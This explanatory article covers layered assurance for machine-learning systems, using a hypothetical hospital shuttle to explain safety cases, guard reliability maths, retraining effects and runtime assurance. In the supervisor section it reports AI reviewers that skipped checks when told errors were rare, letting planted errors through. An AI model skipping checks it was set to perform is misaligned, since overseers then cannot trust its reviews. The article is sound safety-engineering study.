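# Layered assurance: how human oversight, software assurance and AI assurance fit together

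## Human oversight, software assurance and AI assurance explained

Layered assurance means building justified confidence in a system from several protections instead of one. When a system contains machine learning, these usually come from three sources: people who supervise it, conventional software that checks or limits what it does, and evidence that the part trained on data behaves well. Engineers combine them because each has a known weakness. People react slowly and their attention drifts. Simple software recognises only a few dangers. A large neural network can recognise many more, but nobody understands it well enough to predict when it will fail.

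### A driverless shuttle

Established driverless transport systems, such as London's Docklands Light Railway, have good safety records, according to *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024). Barriers keep people off the railway's tracks and a signalling system controls its traffic, whereas public roads have no such control.

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a repeating cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. An example is an imaginary shuttle bus that carries hospital visitors along a public road at up to 25 km/h. Its cameras and its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, sense its surroundings. A neural network turns their signals into a world model, which is a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. A second network plans a path around those objects, and ordinary control software works the steering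 and brakes. The two networks are the shuttle's learned components, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote.

The shuttle has two further protections. An emergency-braking guard, a short conventional program with its own radar, calculates how soon the shuttle would hit whatever is in front of it and applies the brakes when that time falls below a limit. A supervisor in a control room some kilometres away watches video from several shuttles and can order any of them to stop. The operator runs the service only on this road, in daylight and dry weather. These conditions are the shuttle's operational design domain (ODD).

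Designers can sometimes avoid the need for sophisticated perception. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems*, point out that a shuttle with a dedicated track would not need it. This shuttle does, because it shares its road with cars and pedestrians.

### Hazards and safety cases

Bloomfield and Rushby define a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A pedestrian stepping into the shuttle's path is a hazard. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a process in which engineers list such hazards, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, and then design measures against them. The list grows with the design because every protection can fail in its own way, as when a guard brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag and throws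 standing passengers to the floor.

The *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim, for example that a system is safe. Engineers set out those grounds in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. An assurance case has the same form but may concern any property, such as security.

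The top-level claim in the shuttle's safety case is that the vehicle is acceptably safe on the hospital road in dry daylight. The engineers break this into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. One might be that the brakes respond within 0.3 seconds of the guard's command, supported by timing measurements from a test track. Another might be that the perception network detects pedestrians on this road, supported by tests with recorded video.

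Reviewers challenge such an argument with defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step if true. For example, if all the recorded video dates from the summer, a reviewer may doubt that the network detects people in dark winter coats. The engineers must then find evidence that it does or weaken the claim. Under the SCSC guidance, the case's owners should also update it whenever the design, the use or their knowledge changes, which is demanding if the developer retrains the shuttle's networks every few months.

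### Conventional software

Software assurance is evidence that conventionally written software meets its requirements. A *requirement* describes an effect in the world, for example that the shuttle must not run into a person ahead of it. A *specification* describes behaviour that will produce that effect, such as full braking whenever the radar finds an object less than 1.2 seconds away. The *implementation* is the code.

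Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification along this chain. Engineers have to show that the specification satisfies the requirement, given stated assumptions about the surroundings. They also have to show that the code matches the specification and that any leftover code, such as unused functions in a software library, does no harm. Review, testing and mathematical proof can all contribute, because an engineer can read the guard's program and explain why it brakes when it does.

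None of this shows that the requirement was the right one, which is a separate question that engineers call validation. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the assumptions about the environment as often the most fault-prone part of the whole effort. The shuttle's radar points forward, so the guard could fully meet its specification and still do nothing for a child who runs into the vehicle's side.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing the finished vehicle is not enough because it would take too long. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is about even. Airliners need a rate of catastrophic failure no worse than about one in a billion hours (around 115,000 years). The requirement for road vehicles is less strict, but testing would still take too long. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at slightly more than ten fatal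 accidents per billion miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is one in roughly four million hours, so a single test vehicle would have to drive continuously for some 450 years without a fatal accident to have an even chance of another 450 years without one. They also expect the public to want driverless cars to be a hundred or even a thousand times safer than human drivers.

Each test provides stronger evidence when engineers know how the system works. If traditional assurance has already given them strong reason to believe a program is free of faults, *n* hours without a failure can support confidence in about another 10*n* failure-free hours, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

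### The learned component

With a trained network, the chain breaks near the top because nobody knows how to specify "there is a pedestrian in this image" in terms of pixels. Developers train the network on examples instead. The National Academies conclude that the data serve as the specification, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. For inputs the data don't cover, developers assume smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should produce a response between theirs.

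That assumption can fail badly. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Researchers have also made images that differ from an original too slightly for a person to notice but completely change a classifier's answer.

The implementation does not help either, because it consists of millions or billions of numerical weights, and an engineer who reads them will not find out why the network labels one shape a pedestrian and another a bollard. Bloomfield and Rushby noted in 2024 that researchers had begun to link clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but judged that this fell some way short of the understanding required for assurance. Without that understanding, a learned component may not qualify for the tenfold gain from testing.

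AI assurance is the evidence developers can gather from an AI component's data, training, testing and monitoring. Policy writers also use the term for any assessment of an AI system. McDermid and colleagues describe an AI assurance process called AMLAS, in which developers define the component's role in the vehicle, derive requirements for its performance and robustness, and check whether the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for that role. For the shuttle, they might require the component to detect 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians at 30 metres, and check that the data include wheelchair users and people under umbrellas.

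The result is an error rate for a sample of situations. It may not hold for situations unlike the sample, and it can go out of date. Engineers call it distribution shift when the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed where most patients are military veterans.

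Engineers disagree about how much a safety case should rely on this evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum. At one end, engineers give the learned component no assurance credit, meaning they claim no risk reduction from it and rely on the guards around it instead. At the other end, they claim full credit for the component. Bloomfield and Rushby work near the guarded end, but they concede that a guard for a road vehicle may itself need learned perception to identify what is on the road.

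### The human supervisor

Human oversight means that people who can intervene deliberately monitor an AI system to reduce risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight is deliberate, which means an organisation has to assign the role, train people for it and give them a place in its structure. Overseers may take control when the system reaches its limits, or catch and override its errors. The most demanding aim is for the person and the system to perform better together than either would alone.

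To do any of this, the supervisor must get the right information in time, notice the important part and interpret it correctly. She also needs the authority and skill to act, and an available action that would help. In the shuttle's control room, these conditions depend on practical matters such as how long the video takes to arrive, how many screens she watches, whether she may stop a vehicle without asking permission, and whether stopping a shuttle in the middle of a junction makes it any safer.

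A person can use judgement in situations that no designer foresaw, such as a crowd gathering around a fallen cyclist. The evidence for human oversight might include training records, drills and measurements of how often supervisors catch faults, but it cannot include a proof. Gaube and colleagues report that people are poorly suited to monitoring passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting the system's outputs quickly. Badly designed oversight can also create an illusion of control, in which someone is responsible but lacks the means to prevent harm.

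Oversight can also be slower, as when an engineer reads a month of the shuttle's logs, finds a run of near misses at one bus stop and orders retraining. When handing control to a person is impractical, McDermid and colleagues expect designers to have planned a safe response that needs no human operator.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Defence in depth is the use of several protections so that one failure does not by itself cause harm. The term comes from the trench systems of the First World War, as Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts in the NRC's *Defense in Depth*. During the Second World War, engineers at the plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense", which included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a last-resort device that would have destroyed the reactor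 to save the operators' lives. By 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission was arguing, in a report that the NRC (2016) quotes, that even the destruction of a reactor core would endanger the public only if two more lines of defence failed. "Defence in depth" replaced "lines of defence" in the following decade, though Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, found that people have not always used the newer term consistently.

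Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a nuclear plant typically applies the idea. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a strongly assured shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. The limitation system is useful even without strong assurance because it almost certainly makes emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, rarer. Good learned driving could similarly reduce how often the shuttle's guard has to intervene.

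In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) gave the best-known picture of layered protection. He compared defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no damage, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as a supervisor dismissing a genuine alarm. Others arise from latent conditions, which result from decisions by designers and managers and may lie dormant for years.

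*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the metaphor as holes that open and close at random until chance aligns them. Reason's latent conditions suggest that the alignment is less random. For example, a single decision to cut costs could leave the shuttle's sensors dirty and its control room short of staff. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one circumstance makes several layers fail together. The model has had other critics, but Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) reviewed the main objections in *Good and bad reasons* and judged it still relevant, partly because high-risk industries continue to use it. The model helps to explain accidents, but it provides no way to calculate how often the holes will line up.

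Specialists in computer security gave the phrase "layered assurance" a narrower meaning. A series of workshops under that name began in 2007 with US Air Force sponsorship, and the Layered Assurance Workshop (2011) described its subject as building and certifying critical systems from components that already had assurance. ACSAC's *Layered Assurance Workshop* (2012) called it a "bold proposition" that engineers could systematically derive the safety or security of the whole from the properties of its parts. Rushby's slides on secure system design, *MILS Policy Architecture*, likewise built a system's assurance from that of its components. Of the shuttle's three layers, only the guard comes with the kind of assurance these specialists meant.

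### A pedestrian steps out

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 25 km/h, about 7 metres a second, when a man steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. At that speed it would reach him in a little over two seconds. Normally, the perception network adds him to the world model, the planning network slows the shuttle, and neither the guard nor the supervisor has to intervene.

Suppose the network mistakes him for part of the van. The planner works from the same world model, so the shuttle drives on. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a safety check that shares the faulty model gives no protection either, so safety then depends entirely on the emergency backup. The shuttle's guard has its own radar and triggers 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 8 metres left. If the brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second, the shuttle stops more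 than a metre short of the man.

If the guard fails as well, the supervisor is the only remaining layer. If it takes two seconds in total for the video to reach her, for her to react and for her command to travel back, the shuttle covers almost 14 metres in that time and hits the man at about 22 km/h. She therefore offers almost no protection against this hazard, though she may be the best protection against a slower one, such as a shuttle that has stalled across an ambulance entrance.

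If the man had stepped out only 5 metres ahead, he would still have been hit at about 16 km/h, even with the guard working perfectly. Engineers call the risk that remains after a layer has acted "residual risk". The next layer must deal with that risk, but in this case no later layer could have acted in time.

This raises two questions. The first is how much protection the layers give together. Multiplying their separate failure rates overstates the protection, because the layers can fail at the same time, as when low sun dazzles the shuttle's cameras and washes out the supervisor's video. The second is who is responsible for the injury when the network's developers relied on the guard, the guard's supplier relied on the supervisor, and the supervisor, whatever her legal duties, relied on the software.

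## What probability models say about stacking safety layers

If two safety layers each fail once in 10,000 demands (occasions when a layer has to act), multiplying the rates suggests that both will fail together once in 100 million demands. That is right only if the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing.

Now suppose that both layers fail only in certain difficult situations, which make up one in 5,000 demands, and that each layer independently has an even chance of failing in them. Each layer still fails once in 10,000 demands overall. But both fail in a quarter of the difficult situations, so the pair fails once in 20,000 demands, which is 5,000 times the rate we would get by multiplying the two layers' overall failure rates.

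A safety layer's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it fails when it has to act. If two layers each have a pfd of 0.0001, they could fail together anywhere between never and once in 10,000 demands, and testing each layer separately cannot narrow that range.

### Demands that are hard for every layer

The mathematics comes from research on software diversity, in which separate teams write programs for the same job in the hope of making different mistakes. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews two models from the 1980s that explain why this works less well than people had hoped.

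Eckhardt and Lee began with the observation that some demands are harder than others. They defined the difficulty of a demand *x*, written θ(*x*), as the chance that a program fails on *x* if someone picks it at random from all the programs that teams might have written for the job. On any single demand, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². In operation, though, nobody knows which demand will come next, and the pair's pfd is an average over all of them:

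pfd of the pair = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Simple multiplication gives the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one demand to another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand is equally hard. So even teams that never speak to each other will, on average, produce programs that fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

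Suppose that 99% of the hospital shuttle's demands are easy, such as an adult crossing an open stretch of road, and that each of two layers fails on an easy demand with probability 0.001. The other 1% are hard, such as a child half hidden behind a parked van, and each layer fails on a hard demand with probability 0.5.

- Each layer's average: 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599
- The product of the averages: 0.00599² ≈ 0.000036
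- The true rate of joint failure: 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025

The true joint failure rate is about 70 times the product of the layers' average failure rates. Once one layer has failed, there is an 83% chance that the demand was a hard one, so the other layer's chance of failing rises from 0.6% to about 42%. Improving the layers on easy demands barely changes the joint rate. If engineers cut each layer's failure rate on easy demands from 0.001 to 0.0001, each layer's average falls by about 15% and the product by more than a quarter, but the joint rate stays at 0.0025.

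Littlewood and Miller extended the model to layers that different methods produce, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

pfd of the pair = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both layers and negative when demands that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. If the shuttle's second layer had trouble with a different 1% of demands, the joint rate would fall to about 0.000011, less than a third of the product. Designers who give the guard a radar instead of a second camera hope for a similar effect.

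Designers cannot assume that they have achieved independence between layers. In *Design Diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) considered layers that sense different physical quantities, such as a reactor protection system with one channel that reads temperature and another that reads pressure. They concluded that failures of such channels would probably still be positively correlated, and they knew of no practical way to judge the correlation short of extensive testing of the whole system.

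The best-known experiment is Knight and Leveson's, from 1986. They had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, hypothetical groups of three versions that voted on each answer were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups were considerably worse than some single versions, however, so the average does not justify a claim about any particular system. The results support adding layers, but they also show that multiplying the layers' failure rates can underestimate how often all the layers fail together.

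A rougher rule needs less information. Littlewood and colleagues showed that, in a simplified model where each possible fault gets into each program independently, the pair's pfd is at most one program's pfd multiplied by the probability of the most likely fault. If no fault has more than a 5% chance of getting in, the pair should fail at most 5% as often as one program. Multiplying the two programs' pfds would give a much larger reduction.

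### A layer simple enough to be fault-free

Multiplying probabilities is valid again if one layer is so simple that it may contain no dangerous faults. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that they were all correct. The station also had a much simpler hard-wired system, and either system could shut the reactor down.

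Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the complex layer A and the simple one B. They describe B as "possibly perfect", meaning that it might not fail on any demand. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand, which cannot happen if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst case, that it fails whenever A does. The system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is therefore no higher than the probability that A fails on a given demand and B is imperfect.

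Those two events are independent once their probabilities are known. B is either perfect or imperfect from the day its designers finish it, and the answer is the same for every demand, so it reveals nothing about whether this particular demand will defeat A. Hence:

system pfd ≤ (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Hard demands can make failures more likely, but the calculation needs no covariance term because the chance that B contains a fault doesn't depend on the demand.

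The bound holds only under strict conditions. Each layer must be able to make the system safe on its own, and the two must share very little machinery. Perfection must mean meeting the safety claim, because a program can match a specification that is wrong. A mathematical proof of the code therefore raises confidence that the layer is perfect but does not establish it. If a test of the finished layer finds a single failure, the layer is not perfect and engineers must replace it.

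These conditions limit what engineers can claim about the shuttle's guard. It cannot be perfect against collisions in general, because its radar does not cover the sides and its brakes cannot stop the vehicle in time if a man steps out 5 metres ahead. It might be perfect against a narrower hazard, such as a solid object straight ahead at more than 8 metres. The engineers then have to deal with all other collision hazards in some other way.

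### Uncertain estimates

In practice nobody knows either probability exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Seeing A fail in a test might make her wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, which B shares. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability *C* for faults common to both layers:

system pfd ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

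They suggest that 0.00001 is a plausible value for *C*. With the figures above, the bound doubles to about one failure in 50,000 demands. If engineers then improve both layers until each probability is 0.0001, the product falls to one in 100 million, but the bound falls only to about one in 100,000. Further improvements to the layers barely lower the bound unless the assessor can also justify a smaller *C*. British assessors commonly refuse to accept claimed failure probabilities below about 0.0001 or 0.00001 for any system, which has much the same effect.

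Littlewood and Povyakalo found a way to avoid estimating how the assessor's beliefs about A and B are linked. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the method as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 0.0001, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 0.0001, can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below one in 100 million. The remaining 15% doubt is serious because the result puts no limit on how bad the system may be if the assessor is wrong.

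*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) reports that, on the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite number of successful tests may not raise confidence that a program is perfect, because a program that has a fault but almost never fails would pass them too.

Their remedy is to stop insisting on perfection. They call a layer "quasi-perfect" if its pfd is below some very small number ε, which they choose so that the layer would probably never fail in its working life. A reactor protection system that meets two demands a year for 50 years has about a 99% chance of handling all of them if its pfd is 0.0001. The bound becomes:

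system pfd ≤ ε × (1 − *q*) + (pfd of A) × *q*

Here *q* is the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. For some combinations of values, this gives a better result than the earlier method because evidence from testing can now reduce *q*. But unless *q* is large, ε limits how low the claimed probability of failure can go. A fleet of road vehicles will meet far more than 100 demands, so it would need a far smaller ε than the reactor.

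### Guards that act when they should not

So far the only failure has been doing nothing when action was necessary. A guard can also act when there is no danger, and every guard that designers add brings some risk of this. Littlewood and Rushby count both kinds of failure. For a main component with a guard watching it, the total risk per hour is at most the sum of two terms:

- cost of a missed hazard × rate at which the main component fails × probability that the guard is imperfect at detecting this
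- cost of a wrong intervention × rate at which a faulty guard intervenes wrongly × probability that the guard is faulty in this way

They also add an allowance to each term for parts that the guard shares with the main component, such as sensors. A more reliable main component reduces only the missed hazards, because a guard can intervene wrongly at any time during normal operation, however well the rest of the system works.

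Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a probability of imperfection of one in 1,000 is enough for a guard to reduce missed hazards substantially. If a wrong intervention would have serious consequences, the corresponding probability for false alarms might have to be as low as one in a million. If statistical testing showed that even a faulty guard rarely acts wrongly, about one in 1,000 could be enough for false alarms too.

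On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, monitoring software treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as impossible, and therefore as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was rolling that fast in a series of stalls. The software reset a data connection, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked exactly as specified. A high roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data, and proving that the code met its specification would not have revealed this.

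Measures to prevent false alarms can also block real warnings. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel although other tanks held plenty. A separate monitor checked for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its alerts unless both main fuel computers had failed. The monitor therefore depended on the computers it was supposed to back up. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to prevent false alarms.

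### How much testing can show

A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the pfd is no worse than *p*, engineers need that probability to fall to 1%, which takes about 4.6/*p* tests without a failure. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that this means 4,600 tests for a pfd of one in 1,000 and 46,000 for one in 10,000. Running that many tests is feasible, and engineers ran a test of this kind on Sizewell's main protection system.

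The same arithmetic for one failure in a billion hours gives 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need more than 500 years. Each test condition would also have to occur as often as in real use, and the system could not change during the test. After any repair, it is safer to treat the program as new and count only the hours since, because a bad repair can do unlimited damage.

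The tenfold gain from conservative Bayesian inference comes from a worst-case calculation. Suppose that design reviews and proofs have made engineers 95% confident that a program has no dangerous faults. For the other 5%, they assume whatever failure rate makes the prediction worst. This is an intermediate rate, because a program with a high rate would probably have failed during testing and one with a tiny rate will probably not fail soon. Even under this assumption, a program that has run for *n* hours without failure has a more than 96% chance of surviving the next 10*n* hours. Without the prior confidence, that chance is only about one in eleven.

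Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with staged deployment, which they call bootstrapping. A fleet may need a billion safe hours over its life, but only perhaps 100,000 in its first year, when few vehicles are in service. With the tenfold gain, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start, which ten vehicles could complete in six weeks. Each year of carrying passengers without failures then supports a larger fleet the next year.

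These arguments may not apply to a learned component, because nobody understands it well enough to supply the prior confidence, and for many networks there are strong reasons to expect faults. If the shuttle's perception network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 during testing, its probability of perfection is zero. It can still serve as layer A in the Littlewood-Rushby bound, which needs only an ordinary failure rate for that layer, but it cannot serve as layer B. A guard that relies on learned perception has the same problem. Retraining adds another problem, because hours collected on the old network are weak evidence about the new one.

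### How retraining can weaken a guard

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested a shortcut for estimating how often a network's dangerous errors get past a conventional guard, and found that it can fail badly. The shortcut is to measure once what share of the network's dangerous errors the guard catches, then multiply the share it misses by each new network's error rate.

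The researchers trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios with varied routes and traffic. Whenever a version crashed, they replayed the run with a guard to count how many crashes it prevented. The guard was a conventional program that used laser measurements to detect obstacles and could brake during the last two seconds. The table compares the second and fifth versions in two kinds of traffic.

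| Traffic | Network | Crashes per km without guard | Share the guard prevented | Crashes per km with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Earlier | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Light | Later | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Earlier | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Later | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The later network drove better in both conditions, but the car as a whole crashed slightly more often in light traffic and 18% more often in heavier traffic. An engineer who assumed that the guard still caught the same share of errors would have underestimated the crash rate by 39% on average across all four traffic conditions.

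A milder case shows how this happens. Suppose a network makes 100 dangerous errors per million demands, and the guard catches 90 of them. Retraining removes 78 of the errors the guard used to catch but only two of the 10 it used to miss. The network now makes 20 errors, a fifth as many as before. The guard catches 12 of them, so its catch rate has fallen from 90% to 60%, although the guard itself has not changed. The number of errors it misses falls only from 10 to 8, whereas the shortcut would have given 2. If the catch rate had fallen below 50%, the guard would have missed more than 10 errors, and the vehicle would have become more dangerous.

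Terrosi and colleagues showed that the effect can happen, so a safety case cannot assume that it won't. They do not offer their figures as estimates for real cars. Their simulated car crashed every few kilometres, and the set-up did not allow the guard to cause accidents by braking wrongly. They conclude that engineers need to assess the network and guard together after every retraining.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of guards for learned perception, is more optimistic. It recommends retraining the network on the situations that a guard flags, and says this should improve safety in the long run. This may well make the network safer, but the guard already recognises those situations, so retraining on them could remove exactly the errors that the guard was good at catching. Terrosi and colleagues raise this possibility as a question for future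 experiments. Until someone answers it, engineers would do well to also train the network on situations that the guard missed.

### A supervisor with limited time

A human supervisor's failure rate varies even for a given type of demand, because her chance of catching an error depends on how much else she has to check and how often she expects to find one.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes the effect of workload with an inequality. If *V* outputs need review and each takes *L* minutes, proper review requires at least *V* × *L* minutes of reviewers' time. Suppose a team can properly review 1,000 outputs a week, 1% of outputs contain errors, and careful review catches 90% of them. At 1,000 outputs, the team catches nine errors and misses one. If the volume doubles and the team reviews only half, it still catches nine but now misses 11. A manager who counts only the errors caught sees no change.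 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can persist unnoticed for a long time before a specific failure gets through.

Reviewers can also choose where to spend their time. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at an AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks further only if the expected benefit exceeds the value of her time. Her time is worth more when other work is waiting, so either a long queue or a low expected error rate can stop her from checking. Better automation reduces the error rate, and so may lead a sensible reviewer to check less.

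*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this response on AI reviewers, so its results are not direct evidence about people. Given the costs in the reviewers' instructions, checking every line of a draft was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When reviewers were told the rate was 2%, three in four checked nothing. Reviewers who made all nine possible checks caught every planted error, so the layer failed because reviewers chose to skip checks.

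Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, put limited review capacity into a model of layered defence. Three automated detectors watch a computer network for attacks, and an alert from any one of them counts. Analysts review as many alerts as they have time for and dismiss those they judge to be false. The system acts automatically on the rest. If *r* is the share of alerts that analysts review, then:

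- final detection rate = detectors' rate × (*r* × analysts' detection rate + 1 − *r*)
- final false-alarm rate = detectors' false-alarm rate × (*r* × analysts' false-alarm rate + 1 − *r*)

In the model, analysts are assumed to recognise 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms. Raising the share of alerts they review from 12% to 100% cuts the false-alarm rate from 0.126 to 0.007 but lowers detection from 0.971 to 0.885. The modelled analysts can only confirm or dismiss alerts, so they may wrongly dismiss a real attack but can never find one that the detectors missed.

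At an assumed attack rate of 2% of events, full review of 10,000 events would avoid about 1,170 false alarms but let through about 17 more attacks. Leaving aside the analysts' wages, full review is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs less than about 68 times as much as a false alarm.

Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all, but their two formulas alone do not support this. Both rates change linearly with *r*, so with fixed detectors and fixed costs per attack, false alarm and review, the best choice is always none or all. An optimum in between would require a nonlinear effect, such as analysts becoming less accurate as their workload grows, but the model holds their accuracy constant. It also assumes that the detectors fail independently, that analysts pick alerts at random, and that automatic responses always work. If automatic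 responses sometimes fail, the case for human review is stronger. The model's inputs are illustrative and do not come from a real security team.

### Inputs that nobody can measure

These models are most useful for showing which assumption a safety claim depends on. In the shuttle example, raising the share of hard demands from 1% to 2% doubles the joint failure rate, while a tenfold improvement on easy demands leaves it almost unchanged. An engineer can use this result to decide what to investigate without trusting any of the numbers.

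The values these models need are hard to obtain. Measuring the difficulty of a single demand would require running many separately developed programs on it. Knight and Leveson had 27, but a real project has one or two. The probability *C* of a common fault is a judgement, and Littlewood and Rushby took their value from the limits that regulators place on claims. They also admitted in 2012 that nobody had experience of assessing a probability of imperfection, and that they had "little idea" what values assessors would reach. Applying the models to a human supervisor would require knowing how her attention changes as the automation improves.

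Engineers can measure how often the current guard catches the current network's errors by replaying those errors, as Terrosi and colleagues did. But a good network makes few errors. At 20 per million demands, collecting 100 takes five million demands, and engineers have to start again after each retraining. Simulation can generate that many demands, but engineers then have to decide how often each situation occurs, such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

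## Engineering designs that place conventional software around a learned component

Engineers have to measure a guard's catch rate again every time they retrain the network it monitors, unless the guard keeps the system safe whatever the network does. Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, is meant to provide this protection. It pairs a complicated, high-performing controller with a simple one that engineers can verify, and switches to the simple one before the system becomes unsafe. *Runtime assurance* is the broader term for mechanisms that check a controller's commands during operation and replace or modify unsafe ones.

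The main controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system for avoiding ground collisions then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

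### How the guard decides when to take over

A Simplex system repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as holding the shuttle at 25 km/h.
2. The guard predicts where that action would leave the system, and checks whether the backup controller could still keep it safe from there.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If it could not, the backup controller acts instead, for example by braking.

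The check in step 2 is stricter than a check that the system is safe now. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues define a *safe set*, which contains only the states from which the backup can keep the system within the safety rules indefinitely. If the system starts in the safe set and the guard allows only actions that keep it there, it never reaches a state that the backup cannot handle, and the proof of this makes no assumption about the learned controller.

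For a vehicle approaching a stationary object, the edge of the safe set is the stopping distance. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, calculate it from the speed *v*, the reaction time *L* and the deceleration *a*:

*D* = *vL* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The guard has to act before the remaining distance falls below *D*. For the shuttle at 25 km/h, *D* is about 7 metres, so a guard that triggers 1.2 seconds before impact, just over 8 metres away, acts early enough. Above 32 km/h, the same rule would trigger too late, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 50 km/h, the shuttle would need more than 23 metres to stop, but the guard would trigger less than 17 metres away.

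Most safe sets are harder to calculate. Engineers can calculate them in advance, which needs little computing power on board but requires worst-case assumptions, or during operation, which is more accurate but may overload a small computer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two approaches and lets the guard choose among several backup controllers. In three runs, the vehicle stayed within a metre of its path, and a backup controller took over about once per run, for about a second at most.

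According to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying the guard does not become harder as the main controller grows more complicated, and engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. A proof about the guard remains valid after retraining. Terrosi and colleagues found that retraining a network could make its guard less effective, but their guard had no proven safe set, only a measured catch rate, which may change when the network does. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller as well.

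### Guards with and without learned perception

Such a proof needs reliable information about where the system is and what surrounds it. Bloomfield and Rushby classify guarded systems by how the guard gets this information.

An uncrewed aircraft flown by a learned controller may be safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, known as a geofence. A conventional navigation system can track its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Together these systems form a guard that engineers can verify in full, so they don't need to claim any assurance credit for the learned controller. If the guard is simple enough to be fault-free, Littlewood and Rushby's reliability bound also applies. Bloomfield and Rushby call such systems "assuredly guarded".

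A self-driving car also needs information about other road users, signs and the road layout. Its guard may use verified code to check every planned manoeuvre, but the check usually relies on a world model built by a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby call this arrangement "unassuredly guarded".

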